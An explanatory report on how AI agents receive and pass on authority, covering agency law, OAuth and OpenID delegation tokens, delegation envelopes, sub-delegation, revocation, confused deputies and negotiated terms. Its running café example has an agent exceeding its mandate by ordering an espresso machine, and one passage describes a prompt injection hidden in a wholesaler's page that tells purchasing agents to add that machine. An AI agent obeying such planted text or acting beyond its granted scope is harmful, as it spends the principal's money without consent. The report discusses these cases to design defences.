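# How AI agents acquire authority to act: delegation, negotiated terms and the records of both

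## What does it mean for an AI agent to have authority?

An AI agent is a software system, today usually built around a large language model, that plans and takes actions for someone, such as ordering stock, booking a flight or changing a customer record. The person or organisation it acts for is its principal. Authority is the standing to act for a principal so that the act counts as the principal's own. If an agent with authority orders ten boxes of paper, the principal has ordered them and owes the price.

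Lawyers worked out most of what authority means for human representatives long before software agents existed, and engineers describe similar ideas in terms of credentials, permissions and access rights. Both sets of terms now apply to AI agents because agents can use so many outside systems. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting language models to outside software. A growing share of those tools carry out actions.

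### Ability, permission, authentication and authority

Suppose a café owner tells an AI agent to keep the café stocked with coffee beans. The agent monitors the stock figures and orders from a wholesaler's website, where the café has an account and a saved card. One day it orders the beans and a £4,000 espresso machine that is on offer.

The agent had the ability to do this, since a model that can fill in an order for beans can also fill in one for a machine. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a financial example, in which a model instructed to act as a research analyst may still be able to build a valid order for a broker, even where its limits forbid placing one. Calling the model an analyst or a bean buyer influences what it is likely to propose but gives it no authority. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) similarly separates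 an agent's competencies from its authority, which it calls "the institutional dimension of agency". For example, being able to evaluate a chess position is a competence, while a police officer's power to make an arrest is a form of authority that the officer holds regardless of skill.

An agent's technical permissions are whatever the surrounding systems let it do. The wholesaler's site accepts any order from the café's account up to the card's limit, so an order for the machine goes through just as an order for beans does. Someone can change these permissions without changing the agent. *AuthorityLens* (2026) describes a bank that could let a case handler pay directly, or could let the handler only request payments and a separate reviewer only approve them. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has three settings that range from asking for approval to full access, so *AuthorityLens* measures each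 configuration rather than the product as a whole. It calls what it measures "authority", and I suspect that this usage, which is natural in computer security, causes a good part of the confusion.

A permission setting may well record a principal's decision, but it may equally be a default that nobody looked at. The café owner saved a card without ever deciding that the agent could buy machinery.

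Authentication proves who is asking. The wholesaler's server checks the login and establishes that the order comes from the café's account. Surapani and colleagues call authentication "necessary but insufficient", because an agent may hold a valid token (a digital credential that software presents with a request) and still lack delegated authority for that request. Authentication is easy to mistake for authority because, when the owner shops for herself, proving who she is settles nearly everything. When an agent does the shopping, the wholesaler also needs to know who authorized the order and for what task. Security engineers have long called a version of this failure the "confused deputy", an intermediary that uses power it really holds to do something the original requester had no right to have done.

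The agent had no authority to order the machine because the café owner had asked for beans, even though the agent filled in the order competently, the site allowed it and the login was genuine. An agent can also have authority that it lacks the technical means to use, as when the owner tells it to try buying from a second wholesaler where the café has no account.

### How authority arises between people

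The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), an influential summary of United States common law, defines agency as a relationship in which one person agrees that another will act on their behalf and under their control, and the other agrees to do so. The law calls the second person an agent, but this report uses "legal agent" to distinguish the human representative from the software.

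A legal agent has actual authority if, when they act, they reasonably believe from what the principal has conveyed to them that the principal wants the act done. Express authority comes from the principal's words. Implied authority covers what those words leave out, which is important because no instruction covers everything. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2026) gives the example of an assistant who learns at 3 p.m. that an urgent document must reach an office 250 miles away by nine the next morning. The boss gets on the phone before the assistant can ask any questions. The assistant sends the document by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have cost $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl think the assistant likely had implied authority to choose the most expensive option, given the urgency and the lack of direction. Chartering a plane presumably would not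 have been authorized. By the same reasoning, an instruction to keep a café stocked with coffee beans probably covers the delivery charge, and perhaps a similar blend when the usual one has sold out.

Apparent authority, by contrast, exists when a third party reasonably believes that someone has authority to act for the principal, and that belief comes from the principal's own words or conduct. The would-be agent's assurances do not count, even if they are persuasive.

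DeMott's *Agency Law in Cyberspace* compares two American cases that illustrate how much a principal must convey to outsiders before it is bound by what someone does in its name. In *CSX Transportation v. Recovery Express*, a man with a Recovery Express e-mail address arranged to buy scrap railcars, and his cheque for $115,757.36 bounced. The seller sued Recovery Express, which had given him the address, and lost. The court reasoned that an address on a company's domain shows some association with the company but is very little evidence of what its holder may commit the company to. If it were enough, the court added, a night watchman could sign the same contracts as the president. In the much older *Kidd v. Thomas A. Edison, Inc.*, a record company's representative hired singers for recitals on ordinary, unconditional terms, although the company had authorised him to offer only pay that depended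 on each recital's revenue. The company had to honour the ordinary terms because it had put him in a position where singers would expect him to have the usual powers and had no reason to suspect such an odd restriction.

A login or an access token looks much like that e-mail address. It ties an agent to a company, but unless it also specifies what the agent may do, the other side has to guess.

Actual and apparent authority often coincide, and courts can disagree about which one a case involves. The standard example is *Hely-Hutchinson v Brayhead Ltd*, an English Court of Appeal case reported in 1968. Mr Richards was chairman of Brayhead and acted as its chief executive, although the board had never formally appointed him managing director. He signed a guarantee and an indemnity in favour of Lord Suirdale, who in return put money into his own company, Perdio Electronics. Perdio failed, Lord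 Suirdale sued, and Brayhead argued that Richards had no authority to sign.

The trial judge found that Richards had apparent authority. On appeal, Lord Denning thought he also had actual authority, implied from the board's conduct. No board resolution authorised the two contracts, and the office of chairman did not by itself carry the power to make them, but for months the board had let Richards commit the company first and report afterwards. Nobody at Brayhead had to write down a grant of authority or even expressly intend one. The same reasoning may matter when a business lets an AI agent's purchases go through for weeks without comment.

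Denning also explained how the two kinds of authority can differ. Suppose a board appoints a managing director and forbids him to order goods worth more than £500 without its approval. He orders £1,000 worth from a supplier who doesn't know about the limit. His actual authority stops at £500, but the company must still pay because he appears to the supplier to have the usual powers of a managing director. A limit that only the principal and the agent know about therefore gives the principal limited protection against outsiders.

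A principal who learns of an unauthorised deal may also authorise it afterwards by ratifying it, that is, by accepting it and so becoming bound by it. If the café owner discovers the espresso machine and tells the wholesaler she will keep it, she has ratified the order. A principal who knowingly lets a series of such deals stand may have ratified them by implication, and may also have granted authority for similar deals in future. If the agent had neither actual nor apparent authority when it made the deal, the third party has no binding deal until the principal ratifies it.

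### Why an AI agent is not a legal agent

All of these rules concern people, or organisations that the law treats as persons. DeMott explains that a computer program cannot be a principal or a legal agent at common law, because it cannot hold rights or owe obligations. It is an instrument of whoever uses it, like a typewriter or a fax machine. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a model statute in the United States, uses the phrase "electronic agent" for a program that initiates or answers transactions without a person reviewing each one, but the Act's official commentary describes such a program as a machine and a tool.

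Around 2006, DeMott was writing about programs that worked within fixed constraints. A language model that chooses its own steps is harder to compare to a typewriter. Desai and Riedl write about such models, yet they reach a similar conclusion for different reasons. Software cannot consent to a relationship. A legal agent also owes the principal loyalty and care, and one who oversteps may lose pay, become personally liable on the deal or face punitive damages, but a program has no stake in any of this. Some writers have proposed giving sophisticated programs the status of legal agents anyway, mainly to protect the people who use them and deal with them. That would change the law as DeMott describes it.

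Strictly speaking, then, the café owner's software never held actual authority. She bought the beans using a tool. People still use the language of authority because someone still has to work out what she wanted done, how much her instruction left open, and what the wholesaler could reasonably conclude. Desai and Riedl treat agency law as a specification of harms to avoid and goals to meet, and then look for engineering that meets it. They expect software to do better than people at telling the other side who the principal is and how far the authority extends. The law relies on a human representative's good behaviour and fear of liability to get this information across, but developers can build systems that disclose it as a matter of course.

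Actual authority is hard to apply to a language model because it depends on what the agent reasonably believed, and it is far from clear what would count as a model's belief for this purpose. The obvious substitute is to ask how a reasonable person would have understood the same instruction. This test gives sensible answers about beans and espresso machines, but it relies on an analogy between the model and a person, and it leaves the principal arguing afterwards about what the instruction meant.

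### Mandates and negotiated terms

A record made beforehand reduces the need for that argument. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, a theoretical paper without experiments, uses the word "mandate" for the record of what an agent may do on a principal's behalf: its goals, scope, duration, tolerance for risk and other constraints. At a minimum, the principal's own act of authorisation must create the record, the agent's behaviour on the principal's behalf must originate from it, and the principal must be able to revoke it. (Payment protocols use the word more narrowly, for a signed object that carries such a grant.)

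Ferreira tests the definition on a thermostat. Someone who sets it to 20 degrees gives it the task of keeping the room at that temperature for them, and they can change or clear the setting whenever they like. The setpoint meets the definition, though only as a "minimal, partial mandate". A preference that adjusts how an existing service runs does not, because what the service does still comes from its designer's objectives. A slider that makes a music service's suggestions more adventurous would be an example. Yet the same setting can meet the definition if a principal records it as an act of delegation. The answer depends on the record's role, which the stored value alone may not reveal, since "20" looks the same whether a person or the factory set it.

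Although the thermostat passes the test, Ferreira calls it a delegated system rather than an agent, because it holds a mandate but lacks the organisation that agency requires, such as a way of weighing what matters in a situation before responding. A mandate is also independent of ownership. A vendor may run an agent and be able to end its operation by shutting it down, while a customer holds the mandate over what it does. Revoking that mandate ends the agent's authority to act for the customer.

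The definition also helps with instructions an agent comes across while working. Suppose the wholesaler's page had included a line telling purchasing agents to add an espresso machine to every order. On Ferreira's account, an instruction must come from an authenticated source that holds authority over the agent, so the line is only evidence about the page, and a reason to be suspicious of it. Even a genuine request from the owner does not widen the mandate unless she issues it as an amendment.

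Revocability has a close counterpart in the law. Under the American Law Institute's rules, a principal can generally revoke actual authority even after promising not to, and the revocation takes effect once the agent has notice of it. Apparent authority may last until the third party no longer has reason to believe the agent is authorized. If the same reasoning applies to software, a café owner who revokes the agent's mandate would do well to tell the wholesaler too.

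An agent can get the terms it acts on in two ways. A principal can grant it a scope, such as buying beans from a particular wholesaler for no more than £300 a month. Or agents can negotiate, as when the café's agent and the wholesaler's agent settle on a price, a quantity and a delivery day that neither principal specified. Real arrangements mix the two. *Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) describes a rulebook for dataspaces, which are arrangements for sharing data between organisations under agreed conditions. Under the rulebook, agents receive tokens to execute contracts that have already been negotiated. The rulebook also recommends using AI to map one organisation's data model onto another's, but it does not specify who authorises a mapping that an agent produces.

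## How does a principal grant scope to an agent, and what happens when the agent passes it on?

The café owner could grant her agent its scope by typing one sentence telling it to buy beans from one wholesaler for up to £300 a month. The agent would probably comply, but nothing would stop it from spending more. The wholesaler would see an ordinary order from the café's account, with no sign that software had placed it or that a limit existed.

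*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form of grant that would let a service verify that a request comes from an AI agent, which person the agent acts for, and whether that person gave it the permissions it is trying to use. The proposal extends OAuth 2.0 and OpenID Connect, widely used standards for app permissions and logins on the web.

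### What OAuth and OpenID Connect already do

OAuth 2.0 lets a person give one service limited access to an account they hold with another, without handing over a password. In an example from South and colleagues, an online calendar needs to read a traveller's itinerary from an airline. The calendar sends her to an authorisation server, where she logs in and approves the request. The server issues the calendar an access token, which it presents to the airline each time it requests the itinerary. The token carries one or more scopes, which are labels for what its holder may do, such as reading bookings without changing them. The calendar can keep using the token while she is offline, which also suits agents, since they tend to work while their principals are doing something else.

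OpenID Connect adds a way to confirm who the person is. A service called an OpenID Provider authenticates her and issues an ID token, a signed record about her that other sites can check with the provider.

Basic OAuth gives a purchasing agent no good way to act under its own name for someone else. According to *AI Identity* (2026), developers who apply unmodified OAuth to agents end up either letting the agent replay the user's token, and so impersonate the user, or giving it a static key with very broad access. Token exchange avoids both. The agent sends its own credential and the user's token to the authorisation server, and receives a new token whose "sub" (subject) field identifies the café owner and whose "act" (actor) field identifies her agent. The wholesaler can then tell an order she placed herself from one the agent placed for her.

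Scope labels are also too crude. A label that means "may place orders" cannot express "beans only, up to £300". *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that dissatisfaction with such fixed, coarse labels led to Rich Authorization Requests, an OAuth extension that lets software ask for permission in structured detail. The café's agent could ask to order a particular product from a particular seller up to a stated amount, and the owner would approve exactly that.

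### One grant from start to finish

In the scheme South and colleagues propose, the café owner first logs in to her OpenID Provider and receives an ID token, as in any ordinary login.

She then registers the agent with the same provider, so that anyone who later deals with the agent can look it up there. A vendor could do this in the background when she creates the assistant. The agent now has its own agent-ID token, with a unique identifier and, if the designers want it, information about what the agent can and cannot do. South and colleagues illustrate why this information might matter with the example of a physician whose text-only agent logs in to a telemedicine portal using ordinary credentials. The portal treats the agent as a physician and opens every record to it, including a video assessment that the agent cannot process. The agent produces a diagnosis from the text alone, with a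 standard caveat that the physician overlooks. If the portal had received information about this limitation, it could have requested that a person review the video.

The third token is a delegation token, which the owner issues and signs to authorise this agent to act for her. It links the other two tokens by including references to them, for example as hashes (short fingerprints that change if anyone alters the original). It also includes the limits she has set, and either an expiry time or an address where a service can check whether she has revoked it. She can add a summary of the goal, which helps the other side direct the agent to the right place. The mandates in payment protocols, which a later section covers, serve a similar purpose.

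When an order arrives, the wholesaler's server checks the owner's signature, confirms that both references lead to valid tokens, and compares the order with the limits. An order for beans goes through, but an order for an espresso machine fails the last check, even though every identity involved is genuine.

South and colleagues want the owner's signature to prevent forgery and to ensure that she knowingly granted the listed powers. A valid signature is good evidence that someone used her key, but weaker evidence that she knew what she was granting, because people sign things they have not read.

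*OpenID Connect for Agents (OIDC-A) 1.0* (2025) puts most of the same information into a single ID token. In its worked example, an email assistant's token identifies the delegating user and gives the purpose as "Email management assistant". The token lists the capabilities to read email, draft email and view a calendar, but not to send email. Its timestamps make it valid for 24 hours.

### Turning the owner's words into rules

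These tokens help little if the limits in them are vague. South and colleagues distinguish task scoping, which specifies what an agent may do ("draft a financial report"), from resource scoping, which specifies the files, tools and data it may use. Ordinary software enforces resource limits well. If a policy makes a folder read-only for the agent, the operating system can refuse every attempt to write to it, whatever the agent has read or concluded. Tasks are harder to define precisely because nobody can list every operation that drafting a report might involve.

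Plain language covers tasks easily but leaves phrases such as "private emails" open to interpretation, and an attacker may persuade a model to interpret them in the attacker's favor. South and colleagues therefore reject plain language as the only safeguard. They suggest that a user write the limits in plain language and a language model translate them into a formal policy, which the user corrects and approves. In their example, the user allows an agent to read and write in directories about "projectAlpha" but bars it from the financial folders. The model lists the projectAlpha resources and adds an explicit denial for a folder called "financials2023".

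The policy in this example can become outdated. Suppose a colleague creates a folder called "alpha-invoices" a month later. The user plainly meant to exclude it, but the model drew up the policy's list before the folder existed. South and colleagues sensibly suggest requiring human approval by default for any resource that the policy neither allows nor forbids. Too many such requests produce what they call "prompt fatigue", where the user approves everything without looking. Their paper doesn't test how reliably language models perform the translation, which the rest of the grant depends on, and leaves this to future work.

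### The delegation envelope

Armesto and Kolb (2026), in *Toward a Science of Intent*, define scope to cover tasks as well as resources. They treat an action as the combination of an operation, its object, its content, the party performing it, the tool and the time, so the text an agent produces is only part of the action. The same message to a customer might be acceptable as a draft but forbidden as a sent email.

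Their running example is the request "Rebook the trip because the vendor moved the meeting." Before acting, the system turns the request into four written specifications, which Armesto and Kolb call contracts. Each one supplies a predicate, a condition that is true or false of any proposed action:

- $\sigma$ (semantic): the action does what the principal asked, for the right traveller, and gets her there before the meeting starts.
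- $\epsilon$ (evidentiary): it rests on permitted sources, such as the current travel policy and airline availability less than 15 minutes old.
- $\pi$ (procedural): it follows the permitted method, which includes checking the policy before holding a fare.
- $\iota$ (institutional): the organisation lets this agent do it without asking. Here that means a domestic trip, the same cabin and a fare increase of at most 200.

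The delegation envelope is the set of available actions that satisfy all four:

$$D = \{ a \in A : \sigma(a) \land \epsilon(a) \land \pi(a) \land \iota(a) \}$$

$A$ is the set of actions open to the agent at the time, and $\land$ means "and", so a single failed condition excludes an action. For example, a good itinerary falls outside the envelope if the agent chose it using last year's travel policy.

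The agent may act alone within the scope it has been granted, for example by holding a fare or drafting a notification. It must ask about cases at the boundary, such as a fare increase close to the cap. If an action is outside the scope, the agent must either escalate to someone with the power to approve it or not act. For example, it needs approval to buy the ticket or change an international itinerary.

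The boundary case fits the definition less neatly than the other two. An increase of 195 satisfies the condition "at most 200", so it is within scope under the formula. If the agent is supposed to ask about such an increase, someone has to specify how close to the limit it must be.

Armesto and Kolb's probabilistic version gives borderline cases a more natural place. In practice a system often infers whether the conditions hold from ambiguous language or retrieved documents, and it may be wrong. The revised envelope contains an action only if the system is confident enough that all four conditions hold together:

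$$D^{\alpha} = \{ a \in A : p(a) \ge \alpha(R(a)) \}$$

$p(a)$ is the probability, given the contracts and the history so far, that the action meets all four conditions. $R(a)$ measures how serious the action is, and $\alpha$ is a threshold that never falls as seriousness rises. If a company requires 90 per cent confidence to hold a fare, which the agent can release, and 99 per cent to buy a ticket, an agent with 95 per cent confidence may hold the fare but not buy the ticket. An agent that is 97 per cent sure of each condition, with independent doubts, is only about 88.5 per cent sure of all four, so it is not allowed to hold the fare either.

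All of this depends on the probabilities being roughly right, and language models are often overconfident. Armesto and Kolb present a conceptual framework without testing a deployed system. They use "authorised" only to mean that an action complies with the operative policy, which may itself be a bad one.

### Passing authority on

Suppose the café's agent asks a second agent to compare delivery options and book one. The first agent is sub-delegating, and should pass on only as much of its authority as the errand requires. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes six types of delegation, which the café might use as follows.

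| Type of delegation | What the café's agent could pass on |
|---|---|
| Full | Everything it may do itself, with no further limits |
| Scoped, with attenuation | Booking deliveries, but not ordering beans |
| Conditional | Booking only while stock is below five kilograms |
| Depth-bounded | Booking through one further agent, which may not pass the job on |
| Temporal | Booking until six o'clock on Friday |
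| Group | Booking only if two of the café's three partners approve |

A careful grant would combine several of these. Ibrahim and Li write the depth limit as a number $K$, where zero forbids onward delegation and one permits a single further step. For group delegation, they suggest that a trusted check confirm the required approvals before the system records the delegation.

Attenuation is the rule that authority passed on may become narrower but never wider. Armesto and Kolb give a short proof that can serve as a formal account of this rule. One condition is at least as strict as another if every action that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. For example, "spend at most £100" is stricter than "spend at most £300". If each of the four original conditions is replaced with one at least as strict, every action in the new envelope still satisfies all the old conditions, so the new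 envelope is a subset of the original ($D' \subseteq D$). The proof assumes that the set of available actions stays fixed. If the second agent brings an account with another wholesaler, it can do things the first agent never could, and the proof no longer applies.

One scope is not always clearly narrower than another. Permission to read this month's orders and permission to read all orders from the Leeds branch overlap, but neither contains the other. Ibrahim and Li acknowledge that attenuation needs an ordering of scopes, and that each field has to supply its own.

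A service at the end of a chain also needs a record of how the authority reached it. Token exchange can record the user and the agent acting for her. NIST points to a newer specification, Transaction Tokens, which is intended to carry the details of an authorisation through a sequence of calls and narrow it at each step. Ibrahim and Li doubt that tokens suit long chains. If a coding agent passes a job to a ticketing agent on a developer's behalf, the system may need several nested tokens, and their contents are fixed when issued, even if circumstances change.

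Ibrahim and Li instead keep the chain in a live graph, in which each link records that one party has delegated to another. In their example, Bob may view a folder belonging to the engineering department, and he delegates to an agent for one hour. The system lets the agent open the folder because a chain of delegation connects it to someone who may view the folder and because it also has an active session within the department's scope. When the hour runs out or someone ends the session, the next check fails.

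### Revoking a grant after the agent has passed it on

The graph makes revocation along a chain fairly simple. If Bob withdraws his delegation, his agent loses its connection to him, and so does every agent further down that depended on it, without anyone having to find and notify them. But an agent may keep its access by another route. If Alice can view the same folder and has delegated to the same sub-agent, the sub-agent remains connected through Alice after Bob withdraws. A principal who wants to end all access to something must therefore look for every chain that leads to it.

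A token, however, can remain valid after the authority behind it has been revoked. If the café owner revokes her agent's authority at noon but a sub-agent holds a token that lasts until one, the wholesaler will keep accepting the sub-agent's orders for another hour unless it checks for revocation before each order. Short token lifetimes reduce this delay. The delegation token described by South and colleagues also includes a revocation address, which the wholesaler can use to find out that the authority has ended before the token expires.

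The live graph needs a system that every party can reach and trust. Ibrahim and Li assume a central trust domain, which is realistic inside one company, but a delegation chain that runs through a café, a courier and a foreign wholesaler may not have one.

### Two narrower grants can add up to a wider one

Attenuation limits each grant an agent passes on, but not the total of those grants. Suppose a restaurant group authorises a purchasing agent to spend up to £10,000 on refitting a kitchen. The agent assigns the ovens to one sub-agent and the refrigeration to another, and allows each to spend up to £7,000. Both grants pass an attenuation check because each is below £10,000. If both sub-agents spend the full amount, the group will have spent £14,000.

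An attenuation check compares each grant with the one above it but does not count other grants drawn from the same limit. A depth limit would not help, because both sub-agents are one step below the purchasing agent. Expiry dates do not help if both sub-agents buy on the same afternoon. Onward delegation makes the problem worse. If each sub-agent issues two grants of £5,000, together they add another £20,000 of nominal spending power, even though every grant is still narrower than its parent.

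Armesto and Kolb prove a more general point about sequences of actions. An institution may let a user draft a payment instruction and may separately let the same user approve payments, yet forbid one person from doing both in a single workflow. Checking each action on its own misses this. They add a condition $G$ on the whole sequence $s$:

$$D^{*} = \{ s = (a_1, \dots, a_k) : a_j \in D_j \text{ for every } j, \text{ and } G(s) \}$$

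$D_j$ is the envelope that applies at step $j$. For the kitchen, $G$ would require total payments to be at most £10,000. To evaluate $G$, some component needs data on what both sub-agents have spent, which neither sub-agent's token contains.

The usual fix is shared state, in this case one running balance that both sub-agents must draw on and neither can edit directly. When the first pays £7,000 for ovens, the balance falls to £3,000, and the system refuses a £7,000 payment for a refrigerator. The system must check the balance and deduct the payment in one indivisible step. Otherwise, it can approve two simultaneous purchases against the same £10,000 before deducting either.

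The system could also deduct the money from the purchasing agent's budget when that agent delegates. Once the agent has granted £7,000 for ovens, it has £3,000 left to grant or spend. The sub-agents then don't need to share a balance, although something must still record what the purchasing agent has granted. This method is safer but uses the budget less efficiently, because if the ovens cost £4,000, the unspent £3,000 of that grant can't be used elsewhere until someone releases it. (Reserving a budget comes up again where agreed terms become an authorised workflow.) Ibrahim and Li's graph would probably need a similar addition, since the basic model determines whether a chain of permission exists and they don't claim to have a general way of counting within it.

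### Confused deputies

An agent can also become a confused deputy while staying within its own permissions, by using its access for someone who isn't allowed that access. Suppose the café's agent may read supplier contracts and a part-time barista may not. The barista asks the agent to summarise the wholesaler's contract. The contract system recognises the agent and sends it the file, and the barista learns the prices without anyone stealing a credential or breaking into anything.

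In Help Net Security's *The first ten lines of a command policy for AI coding agents* (2026), Vinay Thakker, chief technology officer of KloudStax, recommends that an agent doing a task for one person always use its own identity and attach that person's identity to each request. The agent can then do only what both it and the person are allowed to do. For example, if a barista asks it for a contract that the barista cannot access, the request fails. An agent that works for the whole business, such as one that sorts support tickets, does not belong to any single employee, so it runs under its own identity alone. Thakker would let that agent read the ticket queue but change only routing and labels.

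Thakker also warns about a popular safeguard, the credential proxy. This software holds secrets and attaches them to an agent's requests, so the agent never sees them and can't leak them. But if the proxy attaches credentials to any request the agent makes, it becomes a confused deputy itself. Thakker recommends that the proxy identify each agent separately and restrict where requests can go.

Attaching both identities protects much less against prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the agent reads. For example, the wholesaler's page that tells purchasing agents to add an espresso machine could do so in hidden text. The owner is entitled to buy a machine, and the agent is entitled to place orders on her account. A check of both parties' permissions would approve the order because the request appears to come from the owner. A scope limited to beans would stop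 the order if software outside the model enforced it.

### Responsibility along a chain

A chain can also go wrong even when every agent stays in scope and every request comes from a legitimate source. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) argue in the Google DeepMind paper *Intelligent AI Delegation* that a delegator assigns authority and responsibility as well as dividing a job into parts, so someone has to be accountable for the outcome. A sub-agent will get stuck if it has too little authority for its task, and if it has authority but no clear task, nobody is monitoring how it uses that authority.

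In the study of human organisations, a "zone of indifference" is the range of instructions that a subordinate carries out without thinking critically about them. For today's AI systems, safety training and system instructions set the limits of this zone, and a model generally complies with any request that does not clearly violate them. In a long delegation chain, each agent can become an "unthinking router" that passes on a misunderstanding.

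Suppose the café owner asks for cheap beans for a festival in three weeks. Her agent asks a second agent to find the cheapest beans, and the second agent tells a third to order the cheapest lot available. The third buys beans that will be stale by the festival. Each agent did roughly what it was told, and the purchase was within budget and from the right wholesaler. Attenuation would not catch the mistake, because the agents passed down the authority correctly but not the information about the festival.

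Tomašev and colleagues use "dynamic cognitive friction" to mean that an agent should recognise when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question, and then challenge the delegator or ask a person. A related problem, first described in aviation, is the authority gradient, in which one party has much more experience or power and the other may not voice a concern. A capable agent may assume too much of a weaker one, and the weaker one may accept a bad instruction because its training favours compliance. Tomašev and colleagues also advise steeper authority gradients for irreversible tasks, such as deleting a database, than for reversible ones. That advice is somewhat at odds with the warning, because designers would want both tighter control over a deletion and an agent willing to object to it.

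NIST compares agents that constantly ask for approval to attackers who flood a user with login prompts until the user taps "allow". If every agent in a five-step chain stops to check with the same person, that person may soon stop reading the questions. It makes more sense for agents to ask only when an action is hard to undo or the purpose of a request has become unclear.

### NIST's tenets and the argument over new protocols

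NIST is trying to turn ideas like these into practical guidance. Its National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence opened the project in February with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). NIST asked readers which standards they used for agents, what new problems agents raised, and how to prevent prompt injection or limit its effects. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors published ten tenets in *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026).

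Biometric Update's *NIST sets 10 principles for AI agent identity and authorization* summarises what the principles require. Every agent should have its own accountable identity, distinct from the people and systems it works for but traceable to whoever launched it. Its access should be minimal, temporary and revocable, and people should become involved as the stakes rise. The system must separate what an agent is permitted to do from what it decides to try, and keep a tamper-evident record of its actions that the agent cannot alter.

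On this account, stopping a confused deputy takes four of the protections together: delegation, least privilege, policy separation and deterministic access decisions. In the espresso machine example, the wholesaler needs to know whom the agent acts for, the grant has to cover beans and little else, and text on a web page must not be able to change the rule or influence whatever applies it. The last requirement is a problem for the probabilistic envelope. A fixed threshold is deterministic, but if a language model estimates the probability after reading the same page as the agent, an attacker may be able to influence the estimate.

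The tenets are a starting blueprint, and NIST acknowledges that current standards and technology do not fully meet all of them. On the project page for *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, NCCoE still invites comments that will help settle the project's scope. ("SI" stands for "super intelligence", the term US federal agencies now use for AI under an executive order of September 2026.) The project is due to end with a practice guide that includes example implementations.

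Engineers disagree about whether to close the gaps by extending existing standards or building new ones. Ryan Galluzzo, who leads NIST's digital identity programme, told a conference that the community is split between these evolutionary and revolutionary approaches and that more people favour the evolutionary one, according to Biometric Update's *Traceable evidence will form the basis of AI agents*. He spoke after the project had received around 650 emailed responses.

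The case for extending existing standards is that many of the failures are old. People share passwords with agents, give them keys that never expire, and grant far more access than a task needs. NIST argues in its August post that security engineers have spent decades on these problems and that existing standards already allow short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens. South and colleagues make a similar argument for OpenID Connect, which has well-tested software for renewing and revoking tokens and for restricting them to their intended recipient. They also consider verifiable credentials, which are signed statements that a recipient can check without always going through one central provider. These credentials can reveal less about the user, but developers would have to rebuild many of OpenID Connect's token functions to use them at scale. South and colleagues expect hybrids to be most practical,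 such as an ordinary agent-ID token containing a verifiable credential.

Critics of extension reply that agents break an assumption behind the old systems. One reader of NIST's post points out that a service grants authority at one moment, while an agent may later switch tools, delegate to another agent or find a different route to its goal. Every identity and authorisation can be valid even though the work no longer matches what the principal approved. A commenter from Hushmesh, a company developing an alternative, says that an agent inherits the weaknesses of the organisation running it, including those in its operators and key management. When agents from several organisations work together, each party has to trust all of those arrangements. The commenter wants a new foundation in which cryptographic identifiers link agents, authority and organisations so that others can verify these links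 directly. Hushmesh has an interest in that conclusion, but the difficulty it describes is real.

The two camps differ less in practice than their labels suggest. Ibrahim and Li criticise static tokens, yet they designed their system to accept information from OAuth logins and to add agent permissions on top of a company's existing access rules. Even with new protocols, the kitchen example would still need a shared balance and a rule about beans that hidden text cannot rewrite. The revolutionary argument is strongest for delegation chains that cross company boundaries, where the café, the courier and the wholesaler have no common provider and nobody can keep the whole graph.

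## How does negotiating terms differ from being granted authority?

The café's agent and the wholesaler's agent can settle a price, but neither can give the other authority to bind the other's principal. Suppose they agree on six kilograms of beans every second Tuesday at £18 a kilogram. If each agent had authority to accept those terms, the café now owes the wholesaler £108 per delivery and the wholesaler owes the café the beans. If the wholesaler's agent had no authority to sell below £20 a kilogram, the two agents have still agreed on a price, but their agreement doesn't give the wholesaler's agent that authority.

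| | Grant of authority | Negotiated terms |
|---|---|---|
| Who issues what to whom | A principal gives its own agent a scope | Each side's agent sends the other offers until both accept the same version |
| Whose resources are at stake | The principal's | Both principals' |
| What it creates | A power to act for the principal | Terms, and obligations between the principals if both agents had authority |
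| Who can end it | The principal, generally at any time | Both principals together, or one of them where the terms or the law allow it |
| How it fails | The scope is vague, too wide or out of date, or the agent exceeds it | The agents reach no terms, understand them differently, or accept terms that one of them had no authority to accept |

An agent's mandate and the terms it negotiates can be ended separately. If a café owner revokes her agent's mandate on Monday, the agent can't order anything more for her, but she still has to pay for the beans it already ordered for Tuesday. If the café and its wholesaler cancel the deliveries instead, the agent keeps its mandate and can negotiate a new order.

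### Each side needs its own grant

Agents can agree only to what their principals have already empowered them to agree to. Let $M_C$ be all the terms that the café's agent may accept and $M_W$ all the terms that the wholesaler's agent may accept. The terms they can settle on are those in both sets:

$$T = M_C \cap M_W$$

If the café's agent may pay up to £20 a kilogram and the wholesaler's agent may sell at £17 or more, they can settle anywhere from £17 to £20. According to *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026), a study of supply-chain bargaining, once firms authorise agents to negotiate, the agents' offers and acceptances directly determine the contract terms and the gains. But even a very good negotiator can only move the price within the £17 to £20 range.

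In *Device-Native Autonomous Agents for Privacy-Preserving Negotiations*, Roy and Singh (2026) build software that limits each agent's offers to a price range set by its principal. The buyer and the seller each set a private range, and an encrypted comparison reveals only whether the two ranges overlap. If they do, each agent attaches a zero-knowledge proof to its offers, showing that the price is within its principal's range without revealing the range. In insurance and procurement scenarios with 150 trials each, they report an average success rate of 87 per cent.

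In the last step, the agents settle on the midpoint when their offers are close enough. If a buyer's agent offers its maximum of £20 and a seller's agent asks £20.04, the midpoint is £20.02, which the buyer never authorised. The extra two pence is harmless, but the software has to check the final price against each grant, even if it has already checked every offer.

The café's standing order has a less obvious problem of the same kind. Two deliveries cost £216, which is within the owner's limit of £300 a month, but some months have three delivery Tuesdays, and the beans then cost £324. An agent that compares only the price of one delivery with the monthly limit will accept terms it has no authority to accept.

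Through apparent authority, Lord Denning's managing director could bind his company to an order above his limit, but the extra obligation came from the company's own conduct. Similarly, when a principal ratifies a deal, the principal supplies the missing authority. Negotiating therefore doesn't widen what an agent may properly agree to, although its principal can still end up owing more.

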